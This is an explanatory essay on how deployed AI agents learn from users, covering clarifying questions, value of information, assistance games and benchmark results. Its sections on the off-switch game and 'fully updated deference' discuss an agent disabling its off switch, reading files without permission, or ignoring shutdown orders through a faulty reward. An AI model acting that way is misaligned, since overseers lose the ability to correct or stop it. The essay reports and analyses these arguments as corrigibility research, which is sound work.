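# How deployed AI agents learn from people: clarifying questions, stated uncertainty, requests for advice and online adaptation

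## A fixed model and what its users know

A deployed AI agent is a computer program that people use for real work. It is built around a large language model and can take actions, such as searching files, running code or booking a flight, as well as produce text. Most of an agent's abilities come from training that ended before the user started working with it, but the user or the user's colleagues know much of what it needs for a particular job, such as what they meant, how their firm does things and whether the last attempt was any good. An agent can get that knowledge during use by asking what a request means, saying how sure it is so that a person knows where to check, seeking advice or permission, and changing its behavior in response to what people say and do.

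### From training to release

A language model is a neural network, a very large arrangement of simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. Training sets these strengths, which are numbers called parameters or weights, and they determine how the model responds to a given input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio through the network over weeks or months. This produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but is not specialized for a particular task. Post-training prepares the base model for use. It includes supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat behavior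 that earns high rewards.

Nguyen (2022), in *Enriching Communication Between Humans and AI Agents*, sets out the arithmetic for a common family of methods called policy gradients. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and in a language model the parameters embody it. Suppose the model makes an attempt e and receives a total reward R. The training program moves the parameters in the direction

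R × ∇ log P(e),

averaged over many attempts. P(e) is the probability that the model gave to the attempt, and ∇ log P(e) is the change in the parameters that would raise that probability fastest. A positive R makes the attempt likelier next time, a negative R makes it less likely, and a larger R has a larger effect. Nothing else about the teacher's opinion gets through. If a manager gives a report a thumbs-down because it covers the wrong months, the number −1 does not contain the right ones.

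The reward can come from a program that checks a proof or runs code, or from people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for training on human ratings, uses people's comparisons of outputs to train a second model, called the reward model (Long and Chilton, 2026, *SPEAR*). The reward model learns to predict which output people would prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. The people who make the comparisons are seldom the ones who later give the agent tasks.

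In the usual procedure, as Nguyen describes it, developers lock the agent's parameters after training and test it on tasks it has not seen before. The agent works alone until it stops or uses up its budget of time or computing. Developers release the version with the highest success rate and leave its parameters unchanged until the next release. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, call the product of this train-then-evaluate pipeline a "static artifact".

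In practice, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers go back and forth between post-training and testing, and after release they collect user feedback and issue updates, often by further fine-tuning. They also put the model inside a larger system. ChatGPT, for instance, adds an interface, content processing and web access to the GPT-5 model, and a company can change those parts at any time without changing the model's parameters. The product a person uses may therefore change a good deal over a year, but the parameters stay fixed between updates, even when a user corrects the model.

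### Context and the agent loop

If a model's parameters cannot change, its behavior can change only through its input, as *Memento-Skills* (2026) explains for agents. The input for the present task is the context, which consists of the instructions, the conversation so far, any documents and the results of earlier actions. An experiment in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tests training and prompting separately. In one condition, the experimenters train a model on 20 facts, one after another, then ask it questions without showing it the facts. In the other, they leave the original model unchanged and put the relevant fact in the prompt with the question. A model could receive the sentence "this company's accounting year begins in February" either way. In the prompt, the sentence has an effect for as long as it stays there. Once training has put it in the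 parameters, it can affect the answer to anyone who uses that copy of the model, at least until later training disturbs it.

An agent fills much of its own context as it works. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes agents, in which the language model directs its own process and use of tools, from "workflows," in which programmers fix the sequence of steps beforehand.

Suppose a sales manager tells an agent in early November to prepare "the quarterly sales report". The firm's fiscal year starts on February 1, so its third fiscal quarter ran from August to October, while the third calendar quarter ran from July to September. Both quarters are over, and the manager could mean either one.

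Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, describes what happens next in compact notation. At step t the agent has a goal g, a history Hₜ of what it has seen and done, and a new observation oₜ, from which it produces an action aₜ. The first action might be a query to the sales database, and the observation that follows is a table of orders by date. The second might be a search for last quarter's report. InfoQ (2026) explains how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs this loop using text. A program sends the model a prompt. When the model's output calls for a tool, the program runs the tool, appends the call to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back, repeating this until the model produces a closing message for the user.

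Everything the agent finds out during the task is therefore text in a growing prompt, which has a maximum size. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* points out that this limit, the context window, covers both input and output, and that an agent could exhaust it by making hundreds of tool calls in one turn.

The loop can also include people. In *Building effective agents*, Willison approvingly quotes Anthropic's description of agents, which says they may pause for human feedback at checkpoints or when blocked. Matsnev's notation treats a question to the manager as another action and the manager's reply as another observation.

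### Four sources of doubt in one request

The choice between fiscal and calendar quarters is a gap in the agent's knowledge of what the user wants. The manager has made an underspecified request, an instruction that leaves open something the user cares about. Such requests are ordinary. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, give the example of someone asking when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country, and they cite a count by Min and colleagues that found ambiguities of this sort in 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries. They express the resulting uncertainty as an average over all the tasks a user might have in mind. With two readings, the average is a short sum:

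P(answer | request) = P(answer | fiscal) × P(fiscal | request) + P(answer | calendar) × P(calendar | request).

An example with invented numbers shows why it helps to separate the factors. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the manager means calendar quarters, and it gets the totals right 95% of the time once it knows which quarters to use. If it guesses "calendar", the manager receives the right report with probability 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57. Perfect accounting would raise that only to 0.60, while a reply from the manager settling the quarter would raise it to 0.95. In this sense, underspecification cannot be "trained away" with a larger store of knowledge, as Kirchhof and colleagues put it, because the missing information is about this particular manager. The manager's past reports might supply it. Otherwise, the agent needs to ask a clarifying question, which is a question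 about what the user wants.

After the manager answers "fiscal", the agent may still not know when the fiscal quarter began or whether the database has already subtracted returned goods. The manager may not know these facts either. Kirchhof and colleagues argue more generally that users can usually say what they intend, but may know as little as the agent about the details a task depends on. The agent can look for an accounting manual. If that fails, it can make an advice request, a question about what is true or what to do, to someone in the finance department who is likely to know better.

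An agent that has all the facts may still not be competent to do the task. The firm sells in three currencies and one subsidiary's figures arrive in a different format, so the agent may not be able to combine them correctly. Neither the manager nor the accounting manual can resolve that doubt by supplying a missing fact. The agent can state its uncertainty alongside the result ("the subsidiary's total may be wrong and needs a check"), but this helps only if the agent is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a mistake would be expensive, the agent can ask for advice on the method, or defer by handing that part of the job to a person.

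A single confidence score hides these differences. In Matsnev's example, an agent told to "find me a shirt" may report low confidence because the shop has many similar shirts or because nobody mentioned a size, and it should ask the user only in the second case. His method makes the model output two numbers at each step, one for its confidence in the action and one for how incomplete the request looks. The agent asks the user a question when the second number reaches a set threshold. This is a real improvement on a single score, but the confidence score still does not distinguish missing facts from doubtful competence, and an agent that could look up a fact does not need to hand the work over.

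Finally, the report may end with a forecast, such as whether a large customer will renew its contract in December. That depends partly on events that have not happened. The agent can improve its estimate by asking the manager how the negotiations stand, but some uncertainty will remain after every useful question, and the agent can only state it, preferably as a range or a probability.

Textbooks distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and can be reduced, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance and cannot. Kirchhof and colleagues argue that this distinction breaks down for agents that converse. An agent can reduce its doubt about the quarter if it can ask, but not if it must answer at once. Experts disagree even in simple cases. Suppose a learner has narrowed the possibilities to two hypotheses, one predicting a certain yes and the other a certain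 no. Some researchers measure epistemic uncertainty by how far the remaining hypotheses disagree, which puts it at its maximum here, while others count the remaining hypotheses, which puts it close to zero. Estimates of the two kinds are also hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which these estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

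They concede that the terms remain useful, for example in choosing training data, as long as anyone who uses them defines them. For an agent at work, it is enough to define chance practically, as any uncertainty the agent couldn't resolve by asking questions before the deadline.

### How long an answer should last

In February the manager will want another quarterly report. An agent that asks about quarters again will have handled the request correctly but will still annoy the manager. Avoiding the repeated question requires adaptation, a change in behavior that outlasts the exchange that caused it, and somebody has to decide how long the answer "fiscal" should apply.

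A user's answer may apply only to the current task, in which case it stays in the model's context and is lost when the conversation ends. Kirchhof and colleagues call asking questions purely to solve the current problem "interactive learning". They contrast it with active learning, an older technique in which a model selects examples for labeling to improve on all inputs.

The answer may apply to this user or to the user's team. A program can save it as a note and load it into the context whenever the same manager returns.

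A lesson may also reach all users, whether or not it is stored in the model's parameters. Dong and colleagues at Microsoft Research have a model extract written lessons from records of its use. They then train the model to respond without the lessons as it would have responded with them, which puts the lessons' effect into parameters that all users share. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) instead keep the parameters frozen and store lessons as short written rules that other agents can retrieve across sessions, users and even different underlying models. They work for The Memory Company, which makes the storage system.

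An agent doesn't know how long a user wants a preference to last, and it can do harm by keeping the preference too long or dropping it too soon. "Fiscal" is right for this manager's sales report, possibly wrong for a form that the same manager owes a regulator, and baseless for a stranger at another firm. Long and Chilton describe a traveler who tells a booking agent that a more distant airport is fine if it saves at least $100. If the agent saves that remark as a standing preference, it may keep applying it to trips where a short ride to the airport matters more. They suggest that the agent ask the traveler whether to keep the trade-off for future trips.

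### Scoring a learner while it works

Success on unseen tasks is a sensible measure for an agent that has finished learning. For an agent that learns on the job, it leaves out the early mistakes, which people have to deal with. Theorists account for these by using regret, which is the total reward the best fixed policy would have collected over a period, minus the total the learner actually collected. The best policy is identified in hindsight, so nobody needs to have known it at the start.

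Suppose the manager orders eight quarterly reports, all by fiscal quarter, and each report scores 1 if usable and 0 if useless. The best fixed policy, "always fiscal", scores 8. An agent that always assumes calendar quarters scores 0, so its regret is 8. An agent that guesses wrong once and remembers the correction has a regret of 1. If each question burdens the manager enough to subtract 0.1 from the total, asking every time gives a regret of 0.8, and asking once and remembering the answer gives 0.1.

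A test that wipes the agent's memory after each task cannot distinguish between those last two agents. The usual rules of a standard benchmark of customer-service tasks in banking make learning between attempts impossible, so Tablan and colleagues changed them to keep memory active over four attempts at each task. Nguyen tracked agents' success on held-out tasks during training, as well as their cumulative success over all the training attempts so far. The cumulative measure is similar to regret, since an early failure stays in the total however good the agent later becomes.

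Regret has its own weakness, because it compares the agent with a policy that never changes. Suppose the firm moves to calendar quarters after the fourth report. No fixed policy can now score more than 4. An agent that starts with the wrong guess and needs one correction then and another after the switch scores 6, for a regret of minus 2. Low regret is therefore much less impressive when users' needs change than when they stay the same.

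## The argument for learning during use, and the argument for a fixed model

The sales manager in the example answers correctly, and the agent knows what to ask. Real users and agents are less reliable, so the general case for learning during use needs an argument. It has four premises, and it fails if any one of them is false:

1. Developers cannot know, when they train an agent, everything it will need to know.
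2. Users can supply the missing information at a tolerable cost.
3. The agent can tell when it lacks that information.
4. The gain is larger than the loss of predictability.

### Objections to the premises

Long and Chilton give the best reason to think that training leaves gaps. Users may not know what they want until they see what the system produces, and they change their goals as they go. No developer could have collected this information before training ended, because it didn't exist yet. Nguyen adds that the world keeps changing, so any agent will eventually meet problems that its built-in knowledge does not cover.

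A capable model might not need to be told that a firm uses fiscal quarters, because it could infer this from last year's reports, and better models should need fewer hints. This is a good argument against asking many questions, but a weak one against learning during use, because the agent also received those reports after its training ended.

The second premise depends on people, who tire, sometimes answer badly, and may not know the answer yet. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies a robot that helps someone who is still learning which of several options they like. In simulations, the robot's help improved the results of most kinds of learner. But when the robot assumed that the person already knew their preferences and made only occasional mistakes, it could leave them worse off than with no help.

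Noisy feedback also makes learning harder. Nguyen simulated users of a translation system who gave each whole translation a single score from 1 to 5, with the inconsistencies and biases of real raters. A leading reinforcement learning algorithm of the time did substantially worse with these ratings than with the clean, word-by-word scores that earlier researchers had used.

Part of the problem is that a score gives an agent so little information. If a robot sent to fetch a mug brings back a spoon, a person can instead describe what it did ("bring a spoon"), and the robot learns what that instruction means. In one of Nguyen's experiments, an agent learned from such descriptions to turn instructions into regular expressions, a notation for patterns in text. It succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 0% for an agent trained by reinforcement learning. A program played the teacher, however, so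 we don't know how long a busy person would keep describing a robot's mistakes.

Asking also isn't always the easiest way to get the information. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) found in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that asking first often brings no benefit when the user can easily correct the answer.

The weakest of the four premises at present seems to be that agents recognize their own gaps. An agent that assumes "quarterly" means calendar quarters, without noticing the other reading, will not ask the manager, even if the manager is willing to answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, requested fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased. Language models played the users, so the numbers may not hold for people. The trend is still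 worrying because people are likely to choose high effort for the tasks that matter most. Nguyen's thesis suggests that one cause, which developers could remove, is that the usual test gives credit only for succeeding alone. This leaves little reason to train an agent to notice when it needs help.

The objection to the last premise is that a model that changes after testing is no longer the model that developers tested. This objection applies to online adaptation, but not to clarifying questions or statements of doubt, which leave the parameters alone. There is still little evidence to answer it. Dong and colleagues improved their models over successive rounds of use, and a separate test showed that the training had not damaged the models' ability to follow instructions. But the models were used only to play two text games, Frozen Lake and Sokoban, with no human users, and a developer would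 want to know about every behavior that the original tests covered, not only instruction-following.

### Assistance games

The most developed theory behind the argument is the assistance game. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a game in which two players, a human and a robot, receive the same reward. (Inverse reinforcement learning means working out someone's reward function from their behavior.) The reward at each step is

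R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the two players' actions, and θ stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability distribution over its possible values and updates that distribution as it watches the human act. Its goal, to maximize the human's reward, never changes. If the human makes coffee every morning, the robot learns to bring coffee, but it doesn't learn to want coffee itself.

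The human has a reason to teach because both players gain when the robot understands what the human wants. The paper illustrates this with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.49, so that the human slightly prefers staples. A human who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that staples are better and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the pair is worth 1.00, which is 0.02 less. But the robot then concludes that the two items are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

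An older plan was to learn a reward function once and then optimize it. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes a naive version that people discussed, which was to infer human values from a large database of behavior, such as the internet, and then train an AI to maximize those values. Reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same two stages, with a reward model in between. The AI cannot learn in the second stage what the first stage missed, and a user who objects during the second stage cannot change the goal.

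*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) argues for merging the stages. An agent that keeps learning while it works can plan around answers it expects to get later. In the sales example, it could pull all the orders from July to October, which cover both possible quarters, and ask the manager only when it has to choose. An agent that must finish learning the reward before it acts would have to ask before starting, or guess.

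Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues also claim in *AssistanceZero* (2025) that assistance games remove an incentive to deceive. When the reward is a rater's approval, work that only looks good earns as much as work that is good. The reward in an assistance game depends on what the user wants, so fooling the user does not raise it.

None of this requires the agent's parameters to change. The robot's policy takes the history of the game as its input, so a frozen language model could play an assistance game with the conversation as its history. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built such an agent without any training. A language model generates several things the user might mean, weights each by how well it fits the conversation, and revises the list after each reply. Assistance games are therefore an argument against settling the goal before release, and developers could accept that argument while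 keeping the model fixed.

The practical difficulty has been scale. According to *AssistanceZero*, earlier studies used about ten or fewer possible settings of the reward, in small grid worlds with goals such as collecting lemons. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that the human already knows the reward parameters θ to reduce the computation by an exponential factor. The environment in *AssistanceZero* has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

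Theorists have also studied users who change their minds. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues let the preference θ vary from round to round and give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. They measure regret against the best pair of policies for human and assistant, which choose actions according to the current preference. If the sales manager's firm moves to calendar quarters, the assistant is then compared with policies that use calendar quarters.

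### The off-switch game

An agent that is meant to satisfy a user's preferences but is unsure what they are may have a reason to accept correction. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues worked out when it does in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Their robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell a person what it plans to do and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. Waiting amounts to an approval request, in which the agent asks whether it may take an action it has already chosen.

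Suppose the sales agent wants to merge 3,000 customer records that look like duplicates. The merger is worth +10 to the user with probability 0.6. With probability 0.4 the records belong to different customers, and the merger is worth −10. Doing nothing is worth 0. Then:

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.
- Deferring to a perfect judge is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The extra 4 comes from the bad mergers that the person blocks. The agent waits because the person's decision is evidence about the user's reward, not because it was given a rule about obedience. If the person pressed the switch at random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options.

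Now suppose the judge errs with probability e. The person wrongly blocks some good mergers and wrongly allows some bad ones, so deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e.

This equals 2 when e = 0.4. A judge who errs more often than that makes deferring worse than acting at once.

The same calculation works for other levels of confidence. If the agent thinks the merger is good with probability p, and p is at least one half, then deferring is worth 10(p − e) and acting is worth 10(2p − 1). Deferring is worth more only if e is less than 1 − p, so the agent defers as long as the person is less likely to be wrong than it is.

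| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 8 | 9 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A constant error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who makes fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. That seems optimistic for specialized work, where the decisions with the highest stakes can also be the hardest to judge. They accept that some people should not have the switch, such as an unaccompanied toddler being taken to preschool by a self-driving car. Dishonesty is less of a worry within the theory. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lets the person send the robot a message and shows that the person has no incentive to lie.

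An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but designers can't make it safe by making it as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what the user wants cannot choose a sensible action to propose. In the paper's calculations, the system was most valuable when the robot's uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Like the argument for learning during use, the theory therefore depends on the agent knowing how uncertain it should be.

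### When deference runs out

An agent that is sure what the user wants has no reason to defer to anyone who might make a mistake, as the calculation in the last row of the table shows. Critics of assistance games start from this result because the purpose of the game is for the agent to learn what the user wants, and so become more certain.

Worse, the agent might learn without the person's permission. Suppose the judge errs 10% of the time, so deferring is worth 5. If the agent can disable the switch, read the customer files until it knows whether the records match, and then decide, it gets 6, minus whatever it loses by reading. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that the person is the only source of information in their game.

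Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the general form of this objection, the "problem of fully updated deference". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization, raised it against the research program of Stuart Russell's center at Berkeley, where assistance games originated. The critics argue that an agent that can foresee its own future certainty has a reason to avoid shutdown today. Permanent doubt wouldn't help either, because if no evidence could ever settle what people want, the agent would average over the possibilities and act as if it had one fixed reward.

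Defenders answer that this is a problem only if the agent learns the wrong thing. If the true reward is among the possibilities it considers, and it weighs the evidence properly, it is probably right by the time it refuses an order. On this view, critics want the agent to keep deferring to people it correctly believes are mistaken. Milli and colleagues proved a version of this in 2017: when a robot has correct beliefs about θ, its departures from human orders do no harm on average. Some defenders add that agents are a long way from certainty, so doubt could keep them correctable for as long as it matters. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether the way these agents treat shutdown is desirable or a flaw.

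Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, takes the "bug" side with an argument that requires only a programming error, not a superhuman agent. In his example, a robot can follow a path worth 2 − 52θ or choose an alternative worth 1. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the path is worth either 2 or −50. With probability 0.1, a sign error makes the robot calculate 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ, but it calculates that the path is worth either 2 or 54. Both values are higher than the 1 for the alternative and the 0 for shutting down, so no order from the human can change its choice. In the 5% of cases where the sign is wrong and θ = 1, the human loses 50. This lowers the average by 2.5, which is more than the gains in all the other cases can offset.

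This is a strong reply to the defenders. Their proofs assume that the robot's beliefs are correct, but people mostly want an off switch for when something in the system is wrong. The faulty robot is very uncertain about the reward, but the range of possible rewards it considers is wrong.

If engineers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders, the human can choose the alternative, stop a faulty robot that takes the path anyway, and average 0.9. This fails if the robot can go around the point where the switch works. Carey also tries rewarding the robot for shutting down. If the reward is large, a working robot shuts down too and produces nothing. If it equals the reward the robot expects from carrying on, the outcome depends on whether dodging the switch happens to slightly lower or raise the robot's reward. He concludes that safety should rest on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness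 of one small verified module.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an agent maximizing a single stream of reward cannot meet all five standard requirements for accepting correction across a broad class of problems. It instead proposes a set of separate safety rewards that take priority over the task.

Some results are positive but require demanding conditions. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game agent shuts down when it should if, among other conditions, the person never asks for shutdown needlessly and the agent has all the information the person has. An office agent will seldom have all that information, and if it did, it would have little left to ask about.

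### Who wants how much learning

Supporters of learning during use want different amounts of it. Nguyen, who went on to work with Russell at Berkeley, says his general goal is agents that humans can easily control. He objects to current practice partly because a small group of people can train and modify an agent, while ordinary users, who carry much of the risk, have few means of correcting it. He wants agents that learn from everyday language, convey their doubts and consult people over difficult choices. In his thesis, however, he warns that letting large numbers of people interact with unfinished agents is extremely risky, and recommends using simulated people until an agent is reasonably safe and efficient.

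The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton go much further in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that human-produced data will not be enough for the next large advances, and that agents should learn mainly from their own long-running interaction with the world. Agents would still use feedback from users, but much of the reward would come from measurable results in their environment. Such an agent would come to differ more from the version that was tested than one that only remembers a manager's accounting year.

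A developer who freezes a model after testing knows that every user gets the version that passed. When it fails, engineers can reproduce the failure and test the repair, and one user can't teach it a habit that then spreads to everyone else. These reasons for a fixed model don't depend on any theory of deference. Defenders of fixed releases can also use the assistance argument to support their side. If a procedure can learn what people want, a developer could run it before release, inspect what it learned and ship the result. That would work well for preferences that most users share, but not for one that a manager forms in November after seeing the first draft.

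## When a clarifying question is worth its cost

Every question an agent asks takes some of the user's time and attention. A question is worth asking if the answer is expected to improve the result enough to justify that time and attention. This expected improvement is called the value of information. Decision theorists worked out the concept in the 1960s, and *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents built on language models.

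### The rule for asking

The calculation starts from the agent's beliefs about what the user wants. Let b(θ) be the probability the agent gives to intention θ, and U(θ, a) the worth of action a to a user with that intention. If the agent acts now, the best it can expect is

V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ) U(θ, a).

Suppose it asks question q first. Each possible answer y would change its beliefs to some b_y, and the agent would then choose the best action under the new beliefs. The value of the question is the average of these later values, minus the value of acting now:

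VoI(q) = Σ P(y | q) V(b_y) − V(b).

If the question costs the user c, the agent should ask when VoI(q) is greater than c.

The sales manager's quarterly report works as an example here too, with new invented numbers. The agent gives calendar quarters a probability of 0.7 and fiscal quarters 0.3, and it makes no mistakes in the accounting. The right report is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. If the agent guesses "calendar", it can expect 7. If it asks, it gets the report right and ends up with 10 − c. The question is worth 10 − 7 = 3, so the agent should ask if c is below 3. If the manager replies "use your best guess" one time in five, the value of the question falls to 0.8 × 3 = 2.4.

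Now suppose the manager can send a wrong report back, which takes d in time and annoyance. Guessing is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (10 − d) = 10 − 0.3d, so the agent should ask only if c is below 0.3d. This means a correction has to be more than about 3.3 times as burdensome as a question.

If the report goes straight to the board and nobody can recall it, a wrong one might do damage worth, say, −50. Guessing is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8. For an agent that has to send something, asking raises the expected value from −8 to 10, a gain of 18, so it should ask even if the interruption lost 17. If the agent may also send nothing, which is worth 0, asking gains only 10.

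The agent is 70% sure in all of these cases, so a common rule, asking whenever confidence falls below some threshold, would treat them alike. Dong, Hu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare this rule with one based on the value of information. The tasks had different stakes and included guessing an animal (worth 1), diagnosing a disease from a patient's chat with a doctor (worth 10), choosing flights and shopping online. The value-of-information agent matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, without any tuning. However, the experimenters had to supply the payoffs and the penalty for asking a question. In an office, somebody would have to estimate these, and the manager is unlikely to have put a number on the harm from a wrong report.

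### Information that changes nothing

Many systems instead pick the question that should reduce the agent's uncertainty the most, a reduction called information gain. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of one bit, and the agent's 0.7-to-0.3 doubt about quarters has an entropy of 0.88 bits.

Suppose the agent also has no idea whether the manager will read the report on paper or on a screen. Asking would remove a full bit of uncertainty, so an agent that maximizes information gain asks this before it asks about the quarter. But the question's value of information is zero, because the agent would send the same file either way.

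Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, built a planning benchmark that separates facts that change the best plan from facts that only seem important. The agent has incomplete records, and a person or a simulated person knows the missing facts. A solver, a program that finds the best plan, calculates how much worse the agent's plan could be without each fact. In one task, the agent schedules rides for two vehicles. The records list 11:40 as Vehicle 1's return deadline, but the real deadline is 10:00, which changes the best plan. Vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline sounds just as important, but the best plan is the same with or without it. Four leading models barely distinguished between the two kinds of fact, uncovering 39–52% of those that changed the plan and 32–41% of the similar-looking ones that didn't.

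A fact can affect the result and still not be worth asking about if it doesn't change the best choice. In a candy-making task, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the highest possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best recipe stays the same.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of the value of information. The two are equal when the agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the user's real intention, so it is rewarded only for knowing what the user wants. The paper also restates an old proof that, if an agent updates its beliefs correctly, information cannot lower its expected reward, ignoring any penalty for asking. The agent can always disregard the answer and act as it had planned. The information has positive value only if some answer would change what the agent does.

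Information gain does have the practical advantage that nobody has to estimate payoffs. It also does less harm in systems that limit when the agent may ask. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the agent asks after a tool call has failed because a detail was missing. The agent needs that detail to continue, so a question about it is unlikely to be pointless.

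### An early ranking of questions

The expected value of perfect information is what an agent would gain, on average, from an answer that removed all doubt. In the first version of the sales example it is 3, and no question can be worth more. *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) used the idea to rank questions on technical help forums. Its example is someone who wants help with environment variables on the Ubuntu operating system. Asking which version of Ubuntu they have is sensible, while the make of their wifi card is unlikely to matter. Asking whether they have a specific combination of version, kernel and processor type is too narrow, since a "no" would rule out very little.

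Rao and Daumé scored a question q about a post p as

EVPI(q | p) = Σ P(a | p, q) U(p + a),

where a is a possible answer and U is an estimate of how complete the post would be with that answer added. The formula doesn't subtract the value of the post as it stands. That makes no difference to the ranking, but it means the score cannot settle whether to ask at all.

They trained neural networks to estimate both factors from 77,097 posts, each with a question and its answer. For a new post, the program found the ten most similar posts and ranked the questions people had asked there. Two experts judged each of 500 test cases. In 27.7% of cases, the program's first choice was a question that at least one expert had called the best, compared with 25.2% for a similar network that didn't use the formula and 17.5% for a random choice. These gains were modest, and when the researchers excluded the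 question someone had actually asked about each post, the differences between the neural networks were no longer statistically significant.

### REVOIR

The agent that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built on assistance games, without any training, is called REVOIR. It makes the full calculation for open-ended conversation, where nobody can list the possible intentions and answers in advance. In its version for answering questions, a language model goes through these steps at each turn:

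1. It writes down five things the user might mean and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. The scores become weights that add up to 1.
2. It writes five candidate questions. For each one, it plays a user with each of the five intentions in turn and writes the answer that this user would give.
3. After each imagined answer it revises the weights, drafts the reply it would then send, and scores the draft. The average score, minus the cost of reading the question and writing the answer, is the value of asking.
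4. It drafts a reply from what it knows already and scores that too. If the user can correct the reply, it adds the expected gain from a second attempt. It sends the reply unless asking has the higher value.

In step 4, REVOIR sets the chance of a correction to 1 minus the weight of the most likely intention. In the sales example this is 0.3, the same 0.3 that multiplies d. The penalty for a message depends on its length. In the main runs, there was no penalty up to 100 words for the agent or 50 for the user, and at twice that length the penalty equaled the value of a perfect answer.

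REVOIR looks only one question ahead, which its designers acknowledge is short-sighted. In the ride-scheduling task, for example, a 25-minute limit on each ride doesn't change the best plan for an agent that knows only the records, but it does once the agent has learned the other facts. So at the start, a question about ride limits seems to have no value, even though the answer would matter later.

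The first test was CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous factual questions. One copy of GPT-4o-mini simulated a user who had one reading of the question in mind, and another copy scored the final answers from 0 to 1. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. ReAct is a standard kind of agent that writes out its reasoning between actions.

| Method | Questions, if the first answer is final | Score | Questions, if the user can correct | Corrections | Score |
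|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 1.94 | 0.537 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.564 |
| The same agent, using information gain | 1.96 | 0.526 | 2.24 | 1.39 | 0.560 |
| The same beliefs, asking until uncertainty is low enough | 3.86 | 0.522 | 9.91 | 1.95 | 0.541 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 4.45 | 0.64 | 0.568 |
| Answering at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0.495 |

The scores are close together, partly because there was little room to improve. Even a model that had seen the reference answer scored only 0.619. REVOIR's advantage is that it asks fewer questions. When the user could correct mistakes, it asked about half as many, and every other method that could ask questions asked more.

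The second test, ADAPT, has an agent make breakfast in a text simulation for people with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR was given examples of other people's preferences beforehand. For people not in those examples, it satisfied 56.0% of preferences with two questions. An agent that always asked satisfied 50.8% with 22 questions, and an agent fine-tuned for the benchmark satisfied 42.9% with between nine and ten. Much of REVOIR's performance comes from keeping a separate probability for each preference. When it weighed whole sets of preferences instead, and had no examples, it satisfied 33–36%, no better than ReAct at 37%. How well the rule for asking works therefore depends on the list of possibilities it is applied to.

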